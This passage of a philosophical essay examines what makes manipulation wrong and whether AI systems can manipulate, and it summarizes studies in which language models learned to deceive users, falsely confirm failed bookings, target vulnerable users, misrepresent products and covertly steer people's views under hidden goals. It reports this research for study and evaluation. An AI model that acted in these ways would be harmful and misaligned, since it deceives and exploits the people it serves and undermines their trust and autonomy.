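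| Manipulation is pro tanto wrong | Wrong to some extent, but saving lives outweighs this | He has a moral reason to prefer the honest method |
| Manipulation is presumptively wrong | Not wrong at all, if the presumption fails here | He has no moral reason to prefer the honest method |

Few philosophers accept the first view, which resembles Kant's position that lying is always wrong. The other two allow Irving to go ahead but differ on whether anything counts against it, which is why the last column matters. If Tonya would reveal the location in return for a cigarette and an honest answer about her sentence, many people would think Irving should try that first.

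Marcia Baron combines the two views. She thinks there is a presumption against manipulation that sometimes fails altogether. Plausible examples are an actor who plays on an audience's emotions and a footballer who feints to the left. Where the presumption holds, other considerations can still outweigh it. This is the most plausible of the views, since a footballer has nothing to regret about a feint, while Irving might reasonably regret having lied to a friend to keep her safe.

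Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, defends a similar position and calls manipulation "wrong by default". A default allows for exceptions, which outweigh the objection to an act, and exemptions, which remove it. The interrogator could claim an exception, arguing that the lives at stake outweigh the wrong to Tonya, or an exemption, arguing that she lost any right to complain about his methods when she hid the bomb.

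### Gibert's appeal to other rights

In *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, Sophie Gibert (2023) holds that manipulation is wrong only when, and because, it infringes some other right against interference. She calls this the Reductive View, and she rejects the idea that manipulation is wrong because of what it does to the target's reasoning.

Her argument relies on cases where someone makes another person's reasoning worse without, in her judgment, doing anything even pro tanto wrong. Parmer reports several of them. A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first so that the sweaters and ties will seem cheap. A basketball player taunts a cautious opponent into taking risks. A police negotiator plays on a hostage taker's fragile masculinity to get him to surrender. Gibert thinks that in business a woman may play on the ego of the man she is negotiating with, but may not bring up sensitive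 information to shame him into negotiating badly.

Parmer replies that several of these tactics are more controversial than Gibert allows. Some writers on negotiation think the parties should not mislead each other at all, and rugby players can get a penalty for faking an injury. Gibert points out that nobody owes the hostage taker an apology for manipulating him, but the same is true of locking him up, and locking people up is still wrong by default.

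Parmer explains the acceptable tactics by convention. Boxers may knock each other out because they have joined a practice whose rules allow it, which doesn't show that knocking people out is acceptable in general. Gibert anticipates this explanation and argues that if people who enter a negotiation gave up their right not to have their reasoning made worse, then shaming the man would be acceptable too. Parmer answers that someone who lets a guest into his house has not allowed the guest to smash the furniture. On Parmer's view, the man can complain that the woman invaded his privacy, but not that she manipulated him.

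This works well for games and fairly well for negotiations, but less well for the clothes shop, because a customer who comes in for a sweater has not knowingly joined a contest. Parmer would treat the saleswoman like a negotiator. If no convention excuses her, anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong by default must say she wrongs her customer slightly, and many people will agree with Gibert here.

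Gibert's own difficulty is identifying a violated right in every case of wrongful manipulation. In an example she discusses, Molly and Sue are both interested in Tom, who isn't tall. Molly truthfully tells him that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will give up on Sue. Gibert says that Molly violates Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer finds this ad hoc and doubts that any theory of rights could forbid misleading people but permit manipulating them. He adds that people constantly object to manipulation as such, and that Gibert needs to explain why they would all be mistaken about what bothers them.

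The doctor who makes her patient feel guilty about leaving is an even harder case for Gibert, because the doctor tells him nothing misleading. A right not to have one's doctor play on one's feelings would cover this case, but it looks the same as a right against manipulation.

Renzo criticizes Gibert's view in *Manipulation and Practical Agency* (2025), and Renzo's account of Bianca suggests one reply to Gibert. Al owes Bianca protection because he deliberately turned her reasoning against her, which is some evidence that she had a claim against him not to do that. This is not conclusive, because Gibert could say that Al, like Molly, violated a right not to be misled. A case of pure pressure or misplaced guilt would better test who is right.

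### Mistakes, welfare and social life

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle asked what makes non-deceptive manipulation wrong, if deceptive manipulation is wrong because it deceives. In his 2025 book, he answers that all manipulation induces mistakes, and that it is bad because mistakes are bad.

Noggle's own Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry raises the worry that this account doesn't capture why people experience manipulation as a violation. Someone whose friend tricks him into ordering the slightly worse of two soups has made a trivial mistake, but he may be seriously annoyed with the friend. Bianca's case raises the same worry, because the optical illusion leads her into a mistake as terrible as the one Al causes. Noggle can say that causing a mistake on purpose is worse. That seems true, but then the badness of the mistake is only part of what Bianca can hold against Al.

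Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, gives two reasons to think manipulation is wrong. The first, a Kantian one, is that manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy. The second concerns welfare. People usually know more about their own lives than outsiders do, and manipulators replace people's choices with their own, less informed ones. For example, a wife who tricks her husband out of taking a job abroad because she is sure he would be lonely may not know how happy he was when he last lived alone.

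This is a better argument than adding up the harm in each case, since it gives people a reason to distrust even manipulators who mean well. But it does not apply when the manipulator does know better. On a bad evening, Irving may see more clearly than Tonya what would happen if she went back. If lying to her is still pro tanto wrong, the reason must come from Sunstein's Kantian argument or something like it.

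The same ignorance should make outsiders careful about concluding that someone was manipulated. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe many ordinary sales practices as manipulative in *Phishing for Phools* (2015). Sarah Skwire objected that they infer manipulation from purchases they consider irrational, and accused them of "contempt" for the decisions of people poorer than themselves. Whether or not her criticism is fair, a choice that looks foolish from outside is weak evidence of manipulation.

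Shlomo Cohen denies that manipulation is inherently bad. In his 2025 book he says that it is "not even typically bad", and that it seems so because people think of extreme examples. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he argues that it isn't pro tanto wrong, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. This doesn't quite follow, because every case could have some wrong-making feature even if no single feature is common to them all. Cohen needs at least one case of manipulation that has none. His story of Michael's excellent but flatly delivered advice to Rachel comes close, if one agrees that Michael is manipulating her.

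Cohen then argues that manipulation isn't inherently bad either, because it is a "social lubricant". It helps people cooperate, get past psychological barriers and understand one another where argument would fail or make things worse. Most people wouldn't want to live among hosts who refused on principle to ask a shy dinner guest to carve the chicken so that he has something to do with his hands and a reason to talk to people.

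Some of the disagreement is about what the word "manipulation" means. Cohen counts much more influence as manipulation than Noggle does, and a general presumption against manipulation becomes less plausible as the definition includes more cases that are harmless.

But there can be a presumption against manipulation even though it is useful. Surgery is indispensable too, and there is still a presumption against cutting people open. Cohen could answer that surgeons ask for permission first, whereas a host who asked the shy guest for permission to put him at ease would only make him more nervous.

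## Whether an AI system can manipulate without intending to

In Renzo's cases, Bianca can complain about Al, who deliberately misled her, but not about the odd lighting that caused the same mistake. A computer program that selects marketing messages falls somewhere between the two. It has no ill will, but unlike the lighting, it selects whatever influences people.

### Three emails about a dog

Suppose a dog food delivery company wants to win back customers who have cancelled. A language model drafts three emails, and a program sends each one to 10,000 former customers. Nobody at the company reads them first. The program's only rule is to keep the email that gets the most clicks on a "restart" button.

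| Email | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| "Your deliveries have stopped. You can restart them at any time." | 200 | 2.0% |
| "Restart this week and get 10 percent off." | 290 | 2.9% |
| "Biscuit still waits by the door on delivery day." | 410 | 4.1% |

The program drops the first two emails and sends the third, with the right dog's name filled in, to the other 200,000 former customers. If the rate holds, about 8,200 of them will click, compared with 4,000 for the plain notice. The email works by making people feel guilty, although they may have cancelled because they found a better food. The company also does not know what Biscuit does on delivery day.

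The program kept the third email because it got the most clicks, and would have kept the discount if more people had clicked on that. Nobody chose the email because it makes people feel guilty. But if a marketing manager had picked it because people hate letting down their dogs, most accounts of manipulation would count her as a manipulator.

Under many of those accounts, the program can't count as manipulating. Noggle, Mills, Hanna, Gorin, Renzo, and Susser and colleagues all require the influencer to intend or know something, and the program does neither. Barnhill's definition and a simple bypass account have no such requirement, so the email could count as manipulation under either.

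The trickery account excludes cases in which an AI system seems to manipulate someone without intending to, and *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) calls this a false negative. Someone who thinks manipulation requires a manipulator will reply that the account is right to exclude these cases because they only seem like manipulation.

### Joan's presents and Baron's recklessness

The intention requirement is controversial even for humans. Marcia Baron thinks "a combination of intent and recklessness" is enough for manipulation. The manipulator aims to get someone to do what he wants and is reckless about how he does it. A father who wants his son home for Christmas might say whatever comes into his head until the son agrees, without planning to make him feel guilty. Baron adds that a manipulator need not be aware of his own aim.

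Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. If asked why, Joan might sincerely say that she likes being generous, unaware of any other motive. Manne thinks Joan is still manipulating her relatives into feeling guilty, and suggests that people can behave manipulatively even when they consciously intend not to. Someone who thinks manipulation requires intention can deny that Joan manipulates anyone. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that small children also seem to manipulate people before they are old enough to form complicated intentions, and it would be odd to deny that they can.

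These cases don't show that something without a mind can manipulate people. Joan's resentment explains her presents even if she would deny feeling it, and Baron's reckless father wants something from his son. The email program has no resentment and, on most views, no wants. But Baron's standard applies to the people who run the program. The managers of the dog food company want customers back, have taken no care over how the program wins them back, and have never read the email it sent. On Baron's account, the managers may be manipulating their customers.

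### Whether language models have intentions

If manipulation requires an intention, whether a machine can manipulate depends on whether it can have one. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models lack the kind of agency that moral responsibility requires. A person who sees a dog in the yard has a thought about the dog that means something to her. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, and a wrong reading means that the thermometer is broken, not that it has made a mistake. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer. They learn statistical patterns in text and usually produce each word by sampling from a probability distribution. This randomness varies their output but doesn't make it a choice that the model can own or answer for. Keshet concludes that responsibility stays with designers, deployers,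 users and institutions.

This argument excludes machine manipulators only if manipulating someone takes as much agency as being responsible for it. The example of small children suggests that it takes less. Keshet also relies on the fact that training rewards a model for predicting text, not understanding it. But the reward doesn't determine what a model has to learn to do well, just as natural selection rewarded survival and reproduction and still produced animals that understand things.

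A more modest approach is to ask whether describing a model in terms of beliefs and aims predicts what it will do. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that such descriptions work poorly for early models but well for highly capable ones, whose behavior is coherent enough to support them. The paper leaves open whether the models really have beliefs. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality or agency that people attribute to them. Both papers can be right, because a description can predict behavior without being literally true.

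Even when we only want to predict behavior, models are harder to interpret than people or animals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains that what a model seems to believe changes easily with context, and that models readily treat the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A chatbot that flatters a lonely man might be seeking his approval, or it might be playing a flatterer because the conversation resembles a scene that includes one.

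In *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), Matija Franklin, Philip Tomei and Rebecca Gorman quote a definition of intent that doesn't depend on consciousness. Under this definition, a system intends a behavior if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how that behavior affects some objective. The email program has no intent in this sense, because it does no reasoning about guilt. A language model does have intent if, before writing, it works out that a customer will feel guilty and therefore buy. Investigators can look for such reasoning, but they still have to decide whether a model's written reasoning shows how it actually arrived at its reply.

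### Influence with a function

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson try to explain manipulation without appealing to intentions. In the Cardiff University blog post *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, they test the view that manipulation is any influence that bypasses a person's rational decision-making, whether or not anyone intends it. In their counterexample, someone triggers in Daniel a sudden desire to get drunk and relive the excitement of a former relationship, which bypasses his reasoning but doesn't manipulate him. They are optimistic that they can revise the view to exclude such cases and still count manipulative algorithms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites them for the position that technologies manipulate in a looser sense than people do.

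Klenk similarly proposes that an influence can be non-accidental because it has a function, even if nobody intends it. This separates Daniel's case from the emails. The third email is still in use because of its effect on customers, whereas Daniel's desire was a side effect of whatever the other person was doing. But having a function can't be enough for manipulation, because the plain notice would have had the same function if it had been selected instead.

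Klenk's carelessness account adds a further condition, a lack of concern for whether the influence reveals reasons. A program can't be concerned about anything, but its design can reflect someone's concern. The dog food company could let an email compete only if it gave customers a true and relevant reason to restart. Instead, the program selects on clicks alone, so Klenk can count its influence as manipulative. However, the account would give the same verdict if the plain notice had won. The heat pump salesman with sound arguments raised the same difficulty.

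Klenk also approaches the problem from the target's side. He imagines a version of *Othello* in which Iago is a cyborg. Othello's belief about Desdemona would be wrong in the same way. If a bad dream had given him that belief, the result would be tragic but not manipulation. Klenk accounts for the difference by saying that behavior is manipulated when an injustice explains it, and that technology can enable injustice whether or not it has intentions. This fits a customer who restarts her deliveries out of guilt and later complains that the company made up a story about her dog. But to know whether she was manipulated, we would first need to know what companies owe their customers.

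Sven Nyholm is more reluctant to call machines manipulators. In his chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022), he follows Baron in treating manipulativeness as a vice, and he argues that no current technology is the kind of moral agent that can have vices. He thinks technologies can still treat people in a manipulation-like way, much as a social robot can show emotion-like behavior without feeling anything. He also thinks they can belong to human–machine teams that manipulate people, even when the machine performs most of the task. The second idea is more useful for assigning blame because a team includes people, while the label "manipulation-like," though accurate for the email program, doesn't identify anyone a customer could hold responsible.

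### Models trained on approval and models given a goal

These positions have different implications for two kinds of language model: those trained on users' approval, such as thumbs-up ratings, and those told to reach a goal, such as making a sale, without being told how.

| Position | Model trained on approval | Model instructed to reach a goal |
|---|---|---|
| No intention is needed | It manipulates if its replies influence users in the relevant way | The same |
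| Intention is needed, and machines have none | It cannot manipulate, though its developer might | Only the people behind the instruction can manipulate |
| Machines manipulate in a looser sense, or in a manipulation-like way | Training favored the replies for their effect on users, so the looser sense fits | The model and the company may form a manipulative team |
| Lack of concern for reasons is enough | It manipulates if training rewarded approval however the model won it | It manipulates if it would use any means that worked |
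| The fault is the designer's lack of care | The developer should have checked how the model wins approval | Developer and company should have limited the means |

Training a model on user approval can produce influence that nobody asked for. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) describes experiments in which a small, safety-trained Llama model was repeatedly retrained on thumbs up and thumbs down from simulated users. In one setting, a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another, users talked to the model as if to a therapist about temptations such as drugs, and it learned to encourage giving in when the user would reward that. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable in this way,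 the model learned to identify them from hints that they were gullible or overdependent, while giving everyone else suitable advice.

The researchers also let the models reason on a hidden scratchpad. Some of that reasoning looked like strategic manipulation, which would count as intent on the definition that Franklin and colleagues quote. More often, the models justified whatever training had rewarded, much as Joan would explain her presents as generosity. An investigator who looks only for an explicit plan to exploit users could therefore miss much of the behavior. The experiment shows what training on approval can do, but it doesn't measure how often such behavior occurs with real users, since the model was small and the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behavior.

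El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested a program very similar to the dog food company's. A language model wrote two sales pitches for the same product, 20 simulated customers chose between them, and the researchers trained the model on the pitch that the majority preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. After this second kind of training, a Llama model's pitches beat the original model's in about 56 percent of contests. Human participants also preferred them, in 520 of 925 comparisons.

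The share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent, although the researchers had told the model to stay truthful. One pitch for a watch case included the phrase "soft and flexible silicone material" when the product description didn't mention silicone. El and Zou report this as a 14 percent increase, which is about three more pitches in every thousand. They found increases in nine of ten such comparisons across sales, elections and social media. The exception was the Llama model's social media posts, which contained less disinformation after training. A checker can find misrepresentation by comparing a pitch with the product description, without deciding whether the model intended it, but the guilt in the email about Biscuit would be harder to detect this way.

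When a company gives a model a goal, it matters whether the company also asks for deception. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compared models instructed to deceive simulated customers with models given only an incentive to do so. Gemini-2.5-Flash often deceived when instructed to, but did so much less when it had only the incentive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro remained highly deceptive without any instruction. When a model is instructed to deceive, the intention to mislead belongs to whoever wrote the instruction, and the model resembles a tool. When the company provides only an incentive, Baron's combination of an aim and recklessness describes the company well if it knew the model tended to deceive or didn't bother to find out.

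### What designers answer for

The law often has to assign responsibility without finding that the machine intended anything. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests attributing the designer's intention to the system, or asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as in negligence. The first option works when a company orders a guilt-inducing chatbot. It works less well for systems that develop in ways their designers didn't plan, such as the dog food company's program.

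Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue in Jongepier and Klenk's collection that manipulation by systems built to maximize engagement is emergent, more like collective action than one person's plan. At the dog food company, one person set the sales target, another wrote the rule about clicks, and a third connected the language model, but none of them intended to make anyone feel guilty. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) found that how users explain a chatbot's manipulative behavior affects whether they blame the model, its designers or themselves.

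A standard of care doesn't require finding a person who intended harm, because a company can have a duty to check its emails even if no employee intended any. What counts as enough care is less clear. In the 2026 deception study, training aimed at honesty significantly reduced deception that arose from incentives alone, so developers can try at least one precaution. But when Williams and colleagues used another language model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data, their model sometimes learned subtler manipulation instead. Adding safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behavior only a little. A developer who relied on those scores would have taken some care and still missed the problem.

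A company's responsibility can also change while the program stays the same. Suppose that a month after the emails go out, a woman writes to the dog food company to say that Biscuit died in March. An employee reads her letter, looks up the email and sees that it works through guilt. If the company keeps sending the email because sales are good, it can no longer say that nobody chose to use guilt.

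## Emotional appeals by AI systems

The email about Biscuit made former customers feel guilty but gave them no information about whether they had been right to cancel. An appeal to emotion is harder to judge when the emotion is relevant to the decision. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, a Google DeepMind blog post, King (2026) contrasts two AI models. One gives a person facts that help her make a good health care decision, and the other uses fear to pressure her into an ill-informed decision that harms her. The contrast leaves out a model that uses fear to help someone decide well, as the smoking warning is supposed to do.

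### Three ways to sell flood insurance

Suppose Ruth owns a house near a river and asks an insurance company's AI assistant whether she needs flood insurance. The house has a 1 percent chance of flooding each year, or about 26 percent over a 30-year mortgage. A flood would do about $60,000 of damage, Ruth has $8,000 in savings, and the policy costs $700 a year, so buying it is sensible. Suppose also that the company's managers wrote the assistant's instructions, so that we can set aside whether it has intentions of its own.

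- **The fitting message.** The managers know that people find it hard to picture a flood, so they tell the assistant to give customers the odds and describe the damage. Ruth hears about the 26 percent, the ruined wiring and the months in a rented apartment. She becomes about as worried as she should be and buys the policy.
- **The inflated message.** The managers sell the policy only to people who need it, but they think customers shrug off a figure like 1 percent. They tell the assistant to make the danger sound worse than it is. It leaves out the odds and describes a family who drowned in another town, although floods on Ruth's street only come up to the knee. She buys the policy because she is terrified for her children.
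- **The sales-tested message.** The managers have the assistant try 200 messages and keep whichever sells the most policies. The winner happens to match the fitting message word for word. The managers would frighten people in hilltop houses too, if that sold policies.

| Account | Fitting message | Inflated message | Sales-tested message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass account | Not manipulation, if fitting fear counts as part of reasoning | Manipulation | Same as the fitting message |
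| Trickery and mistake accounts | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Reason-tracking account | Not manipulation | Not manipulation, because the managers use it only on people who need the policy | Manipulation |
| Carelessness account | Not manipulation | Manipulation | Manipulation |
| Hidden-influence account | Not manipulation | Manipulation, if Ruth couldn't easily spot the exaggeration | Depends on whether the managers mean to hide how they chose it |

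One of Irving's ten tactics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is to induce an emotion that makes an option seem more appropriate than it is. The inflated message does this by making a sensible purchase look like a matter of life and death.

### Where the verdicts differ

The bypass account gives a plausible verdict on the fitting message only if fear can be part of reasoning. Dow's *The Persuasive Use of Emotions* examines what this would require. To help justify a belief, an emotion apparently has to resemble one. It must represent the world as being a certain way, the person must accept that representation as true, and the emotion itself must be able to be justified or unjustified. Ruth's fear after the fitting message seems to qualify, since it represents a flood as a serious danger and the odds support it. After the inflated message, she fears that her children will drown, and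 nothing she has learned about her own street supports that.

A fear can also be accurate about the danger and still make someone act too quickly. Frightened people want to act at once, but Ruth could reasonably take a week to compare prices. If the assistant kept describing ruined kitchens until she paid, it would be using that urge against her, even if everything it told her about the river was true.

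The trickery and reason-tracking accounts imply opposite verdicts on both the inflated message and the sales-tested one. On the reconstructed reason-tracking test, the inflated message resembles the dentist's appointment card, because the managers wouldn't use it on someone with no good reason to buy. This is hard to accept, since Ruth may lie awake whenever it rains, or sell a house she loves, over a danger the managers knew they were exaggerating. But after the sales-tested message, she has no more to complain about than the heat pump salesman's customer. The trickery account seems to do better in Ruth's own case.

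The reason-tracking account looks stronger when we consider the other customers. If the assistant sends the sales-tested message to 50,000 people, some of them will live on hills, and the message will frighten them about a flood that will almost certainly never come. Defenders of the trickery account can also object to those messages, at least if the managers realize that the fear is baseless, but would still deny that anyone manipulated Ruth.

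Someone with only a transcript and some facts about the river could detect the inflated message but couldn't tell the fitting message from the sales-tested one, because those two have the same wording.

### Google DeepMind's nine experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, March 2026), published by Google DeepMind, reports the largest set of experiments on manipulation by a chatbot described here. The nine experiments, with 10,101 participants, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on public policy, finance and health, each in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

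Participants began by placing their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, for instance, they might say how far they supported live facial recognition by the police. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three groups:

- **Explicit steering.** Participants talked to a model that had a covert goal, such as turning them against the policy, and instructions to use particular manipulative cues to reach it.
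- **Non-explicit steering.** Participants talked to a model that had a covert goal but no instruction to use the cues. The researchers told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.
- **Control without AI.** Participants turned over cards with short arguments or reviews that favored one side.

Each conversation lasted at least five exchanges. Participants then gave their view again and had a chance to act on it. They could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus payment, stake a bonus on their investment plan, or give up some of their bonus for a trial of a dietary supplement. Participants learned at the end that the charities, funds and supplements were fictitious.

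The next table covers people who started on the opposite side of the midpoint from the model or the cards, and shows the share who ended up on the favored side.

| Topic | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Finance | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

Steering also affected some of what participants did. In the finance experiments, 62 percent of participants staked bonus money on their plan after explicit steering and 60 percent after non-explicit steering, compared with 52 percent after the cards. The shares who signed a petition were 40, 39 and 34 percent, respectively. Neither kind of steering significantly increased donations.

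In the health experiments, the model with only a covert goal did no better than the cards. It was worse at strengthening people's existing leanings, succeeding in 50 percent of cases, compared with 58 percent for the cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safety guardrails on health may have made it less engaging, and participants found it repetitive. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from a focus group.

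The control group makes these results harder to interpret because its cards were slanted too, and the researchers passed them off as summaries of search results, analysts' opinions or customer reviews. On a hidden-influence account, the cards may also have been manipulative. The experiments therefore show how much more a slanted conversation influences people than slanted reading does. No participants talked to a model without a covert goal, so the extra influence could come partly from the conversation itself.

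Results for Indian participants also differed significantly from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their views but more likely to act on them. King adds that behavior in a controlled study does not necessarily predict behavior elsewhere.

### Eight manipulative cues

A manipulative cue is a feature of a message that evaluators count as a sign of manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues chose eight after consulting outside experts in psychology, sociology, political science and economics. Only some of the cues' definitions require the message to mislead or treat someone unfairly.

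| Cue | What counts | Must it mislead or be unfair? |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Stirring up excessive negative emotion by exaggerating or inventing dangers | Yes |
| False promises | Tempting someone with a reward that is very unlikely to arrive | Yes |
| Othering and maligning | Attributing bad characteristics to an out-group, including unfair blame | Only in the case of blame |
| Appeal to guilt | Making someone feel that they have acted badly or are failing to act well | No |
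| Doubt in one's environment | Raising questions about information from other people, institutions or the news | No |
| Doubt in one's perception | Questioning someone's perspective, abilities or memory | No |
| Social conformity pressure | Pressing someone to follow the norms of a person, group or society | No |
| False urgency or scarcity | Pressing for a decision by stressing limited time or supply, a use of cognitive bias | In the name, but not in the definition |

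For fear, this is close to the trickery account. The inflated message to Ruth contains the cue, while the fitting and sales-tested messages do not. But if the assistant reminded Ruth that her children would lose their home too, this could count as an appeal to guilt, even though the reminder is true and relevant. Questioning an unreliable news report could likewise count as sowing doubt. A high rate of cues therefore does not necessarily mean a high rate of trickery.

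Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to identify which cues were present in each response in the public policy experiments. It detected at least one cue in 30.3 percent of responses under explicit steering and in 8.8 percent under non-explicit steering. The most common were appeals to fear, maligning others and appeals to guilt.

In separate conversations with simulated participants, the rates were 64.5 and 22.3 percent. They fell to 1.9 percent when the researchers only asked the model to help the simulated participant reach a decision. This suggests that giving a model a side to argue for can lead it to use such tactics even if nobody asks for them.

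The judge matched the experts' labels about 95 percent of the time on clear examples. On a harder set of responses, which an earlier version of the judge had flagged, it agreed with human raters only 57 percent of the time. Experts who looked at a small sample of the hard cases barely agreed with the judge and agreed with laypeople no better than chance. The difference between 30.3 and 8.8 percent is large enough to take seriously, but the exact rates depend heavily on what the judge counts.

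The rates would also be very different on an account that treats a hidden intention as enough for manipulation. The model hid its goal throughout every conversation in both steering conditions, so all of these conversations would count as manipulative, including those in which the judge found no cue.

### More cues without more influence

Telling the model to use cues more than tripled how often they appeared in the policy conversations. But participants who talked to that model about policy were not significantly more likely to change their views, sign a petition or donate than those who talked to a model with only a covert goal. Akbulut and colleagues made twelve such comparisons across all three topics. The model told to use cues did significantly better in three of them, one in finance and two in health. The researchers measured cue rates only for policy, so they can't tell whether cues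 explain those three differences.

Among the individual cues the researchers examined, appeals to fear and guilt correlated with less change in participants' beliefs, while maligning others and sowing doubt correlated with more. They did not adjust these correlations for the number of relationships they tested. They corrected the results in a revised version of the paper because of a problem with how they had filtered the data.

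The model could choose when to use fear, and it may have done so mainly when a participant was already resisting. That resistance would explain both the fear appeals and the lack of change, so the result doesn't show that frightening people makes them harder to influence. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning some participants to a model that appeals to fear and others to a model that makes the same case without it.

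Still, the results count against a common view of emotional manipulation, that fear and guilt reliably move people whatever they think. If these cues bypassed reasoning and worked that reliably, tripling the overall rate of cues would probably have had a visible effect.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two ways manipulation can harm people. Manipulation does process harm by undermining a person's ability to deliberate, and they hold that it does so even when the attempt fails. It does outcome harm when it changes what a person believes or does in a way that is bad for her. The inflated message does Ruth process harm and causes her nights of worry, but buying the policy otherwise leaves her better off.

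The researchers use the rate of cues and changes in belief and behavior as proxies for process harm and outcome harm, respectively. A cue may be harmless in context, as the reminder about Ruth's children might be. A good argument can change beliefs, which is why the researchers call their second measure "persuasive efficacy" and not manipulative efficacy. A change may also be harmless, such as coming to prefer one fictitious supplement to another.

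Noggle's 1996 account and the carelessness account cover failed attempts at manipulation, so the finding that more cues did not produce more influence is no objection to them. Barnhill's definition covers only successful influence, so applying it requires evidence about the recipient. The experiments suggest that counting cues in a transcript is a poor substitute for that evidence.

On policy questions, explicit steering produced over three times as many manipulative cues as non-explicit steering, but changed people's minds about equally often. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that developers should measure both cues and changes of opinion. This seems right, since training a model to avoid the eight cues might leave its influence on people's opinions nearly unchanged.

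### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

Process and outcome also diverged in an experiment that varied the purpose of the influence. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) introduced PUPPET, a scheme for classifying emotional manipulation by chatbots, and ran a study with 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant chose an everyday question about work or education, money, privacy, health or relationships, and discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Before and after the conversation, participants rated how much they agreed with a statement related to the model's hidden incentive.

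The researchers divided participants into six groups. The model had a hidden harmful incentive in two groups, a hidden prosocial incentive in two, and instructions to stay neutral in the other two. With a lonely user, for example, the harmful version encouraged dependence on the chatbot, while the prosocial version encouraged the user to seek support from other people. In each pair of groups, one model had a profile of the participant and the other did not.

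On each turn, a model with a hidden incentive received three randomly drawn tactics and could use one or none. The full list included fear, guilt, flattery, anger, pity and hope, and less emotional tactics such as appeals to authority. The instructions told the model to choose a tactic "if relevant to advance your hidden incentive", but did not tell it to check whether the user had any reason to feel afraid or guilty. The method therefore closely fits Klenk's description of careless influence, whichever incentive the model had.

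| Model's incentive | Average shift without a profile | Average shift with a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.70 points | 10.38 points |
| Prosocial | −2.77 points | −0.36 points |
| None | 3.45 points | −0.50 points |

Shifts were measured on a 100-point scale, and for models with an incentive, a positive number means movement in the direction the incentive favored. Models with harmful incentives moved people by about 10 points, while the effect of models with prosocial incentives was indistinguishable from zero. The profile made no significant difference with either kind of incentive. Across all four groups with a hidden incentive, the average shift was 5.83 points, compared with 1.44 for the neutral models. This difference was small but statistically significant.

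These results don't show that chatbots are more persuasive when their aims are harmful. Shen and colleagues suggest that many participants may already have agreed with the prosocial statements, which would leave little room to move them further. The models with prosocial incentives do seem to have pursued them. Human raters scored a small sample of conversations for how strongly the model pursued a hidden incentive. The four groups with an incentive averaged 4.54 out of 5, and each averaged at least 4, while the neutral models averaged 1.42.

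On the carelessness account, a model that secretly pushes a lonely man toward his friends is as manipulative as one that secretly pushes him toward itself. Barnhill can distinguish them, because having friends is typically in his interest. But her verdict on the first model would also depend on how it pushed him. If it made him ashamed of being alone, it might have given him an emotion that is typically bad for people, even though it moved him toward his friends.

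The study is less informative about particular emotions. The researchers did not expose some participants to appeals to fear and others to flattery, and the models could also use tactics that had little to do with emotion. The results therefore mainly show what happens when a chatbot pursues a hidden aim with a mix of tactics.

Shen and colleagues also tested several existing methods for detecting manipulation in text, and none correlated well with how far people's beliefs had moved. This agrees with Google DeepMind's finding that the number of cues in a conversation is a poor guide to its effect. Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the change directly, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 between predicted and actual changes.

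As in the DISARM experiment, human raters often disagreed about the tactics. Two trained raters chose the same tactic for only 55 percent of the replies. They agreed much more about how strongly a model was pursuing a hidden incentive, although they compared only 17 conversations. If the pattern holds in larger samples, evaluators may agree more easily about a chatbot's hidden incentive than about whether a particular sentence exploits someone's fear.

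## Personalized messages and selected facts

Shen and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o a profile of each participant made no significant difference to how persuasive it was. This may surprise people who worry about AI adapting its messages to each individual. *The Promise of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion* defines personalized persuasion as tailoring a message to someone's "unique preferences, needs, and motivations". This definition covers practices that seem morally different, such as fitting a message to what a person knows, what she values, or her psychological weak points.

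### One savings plan for three people

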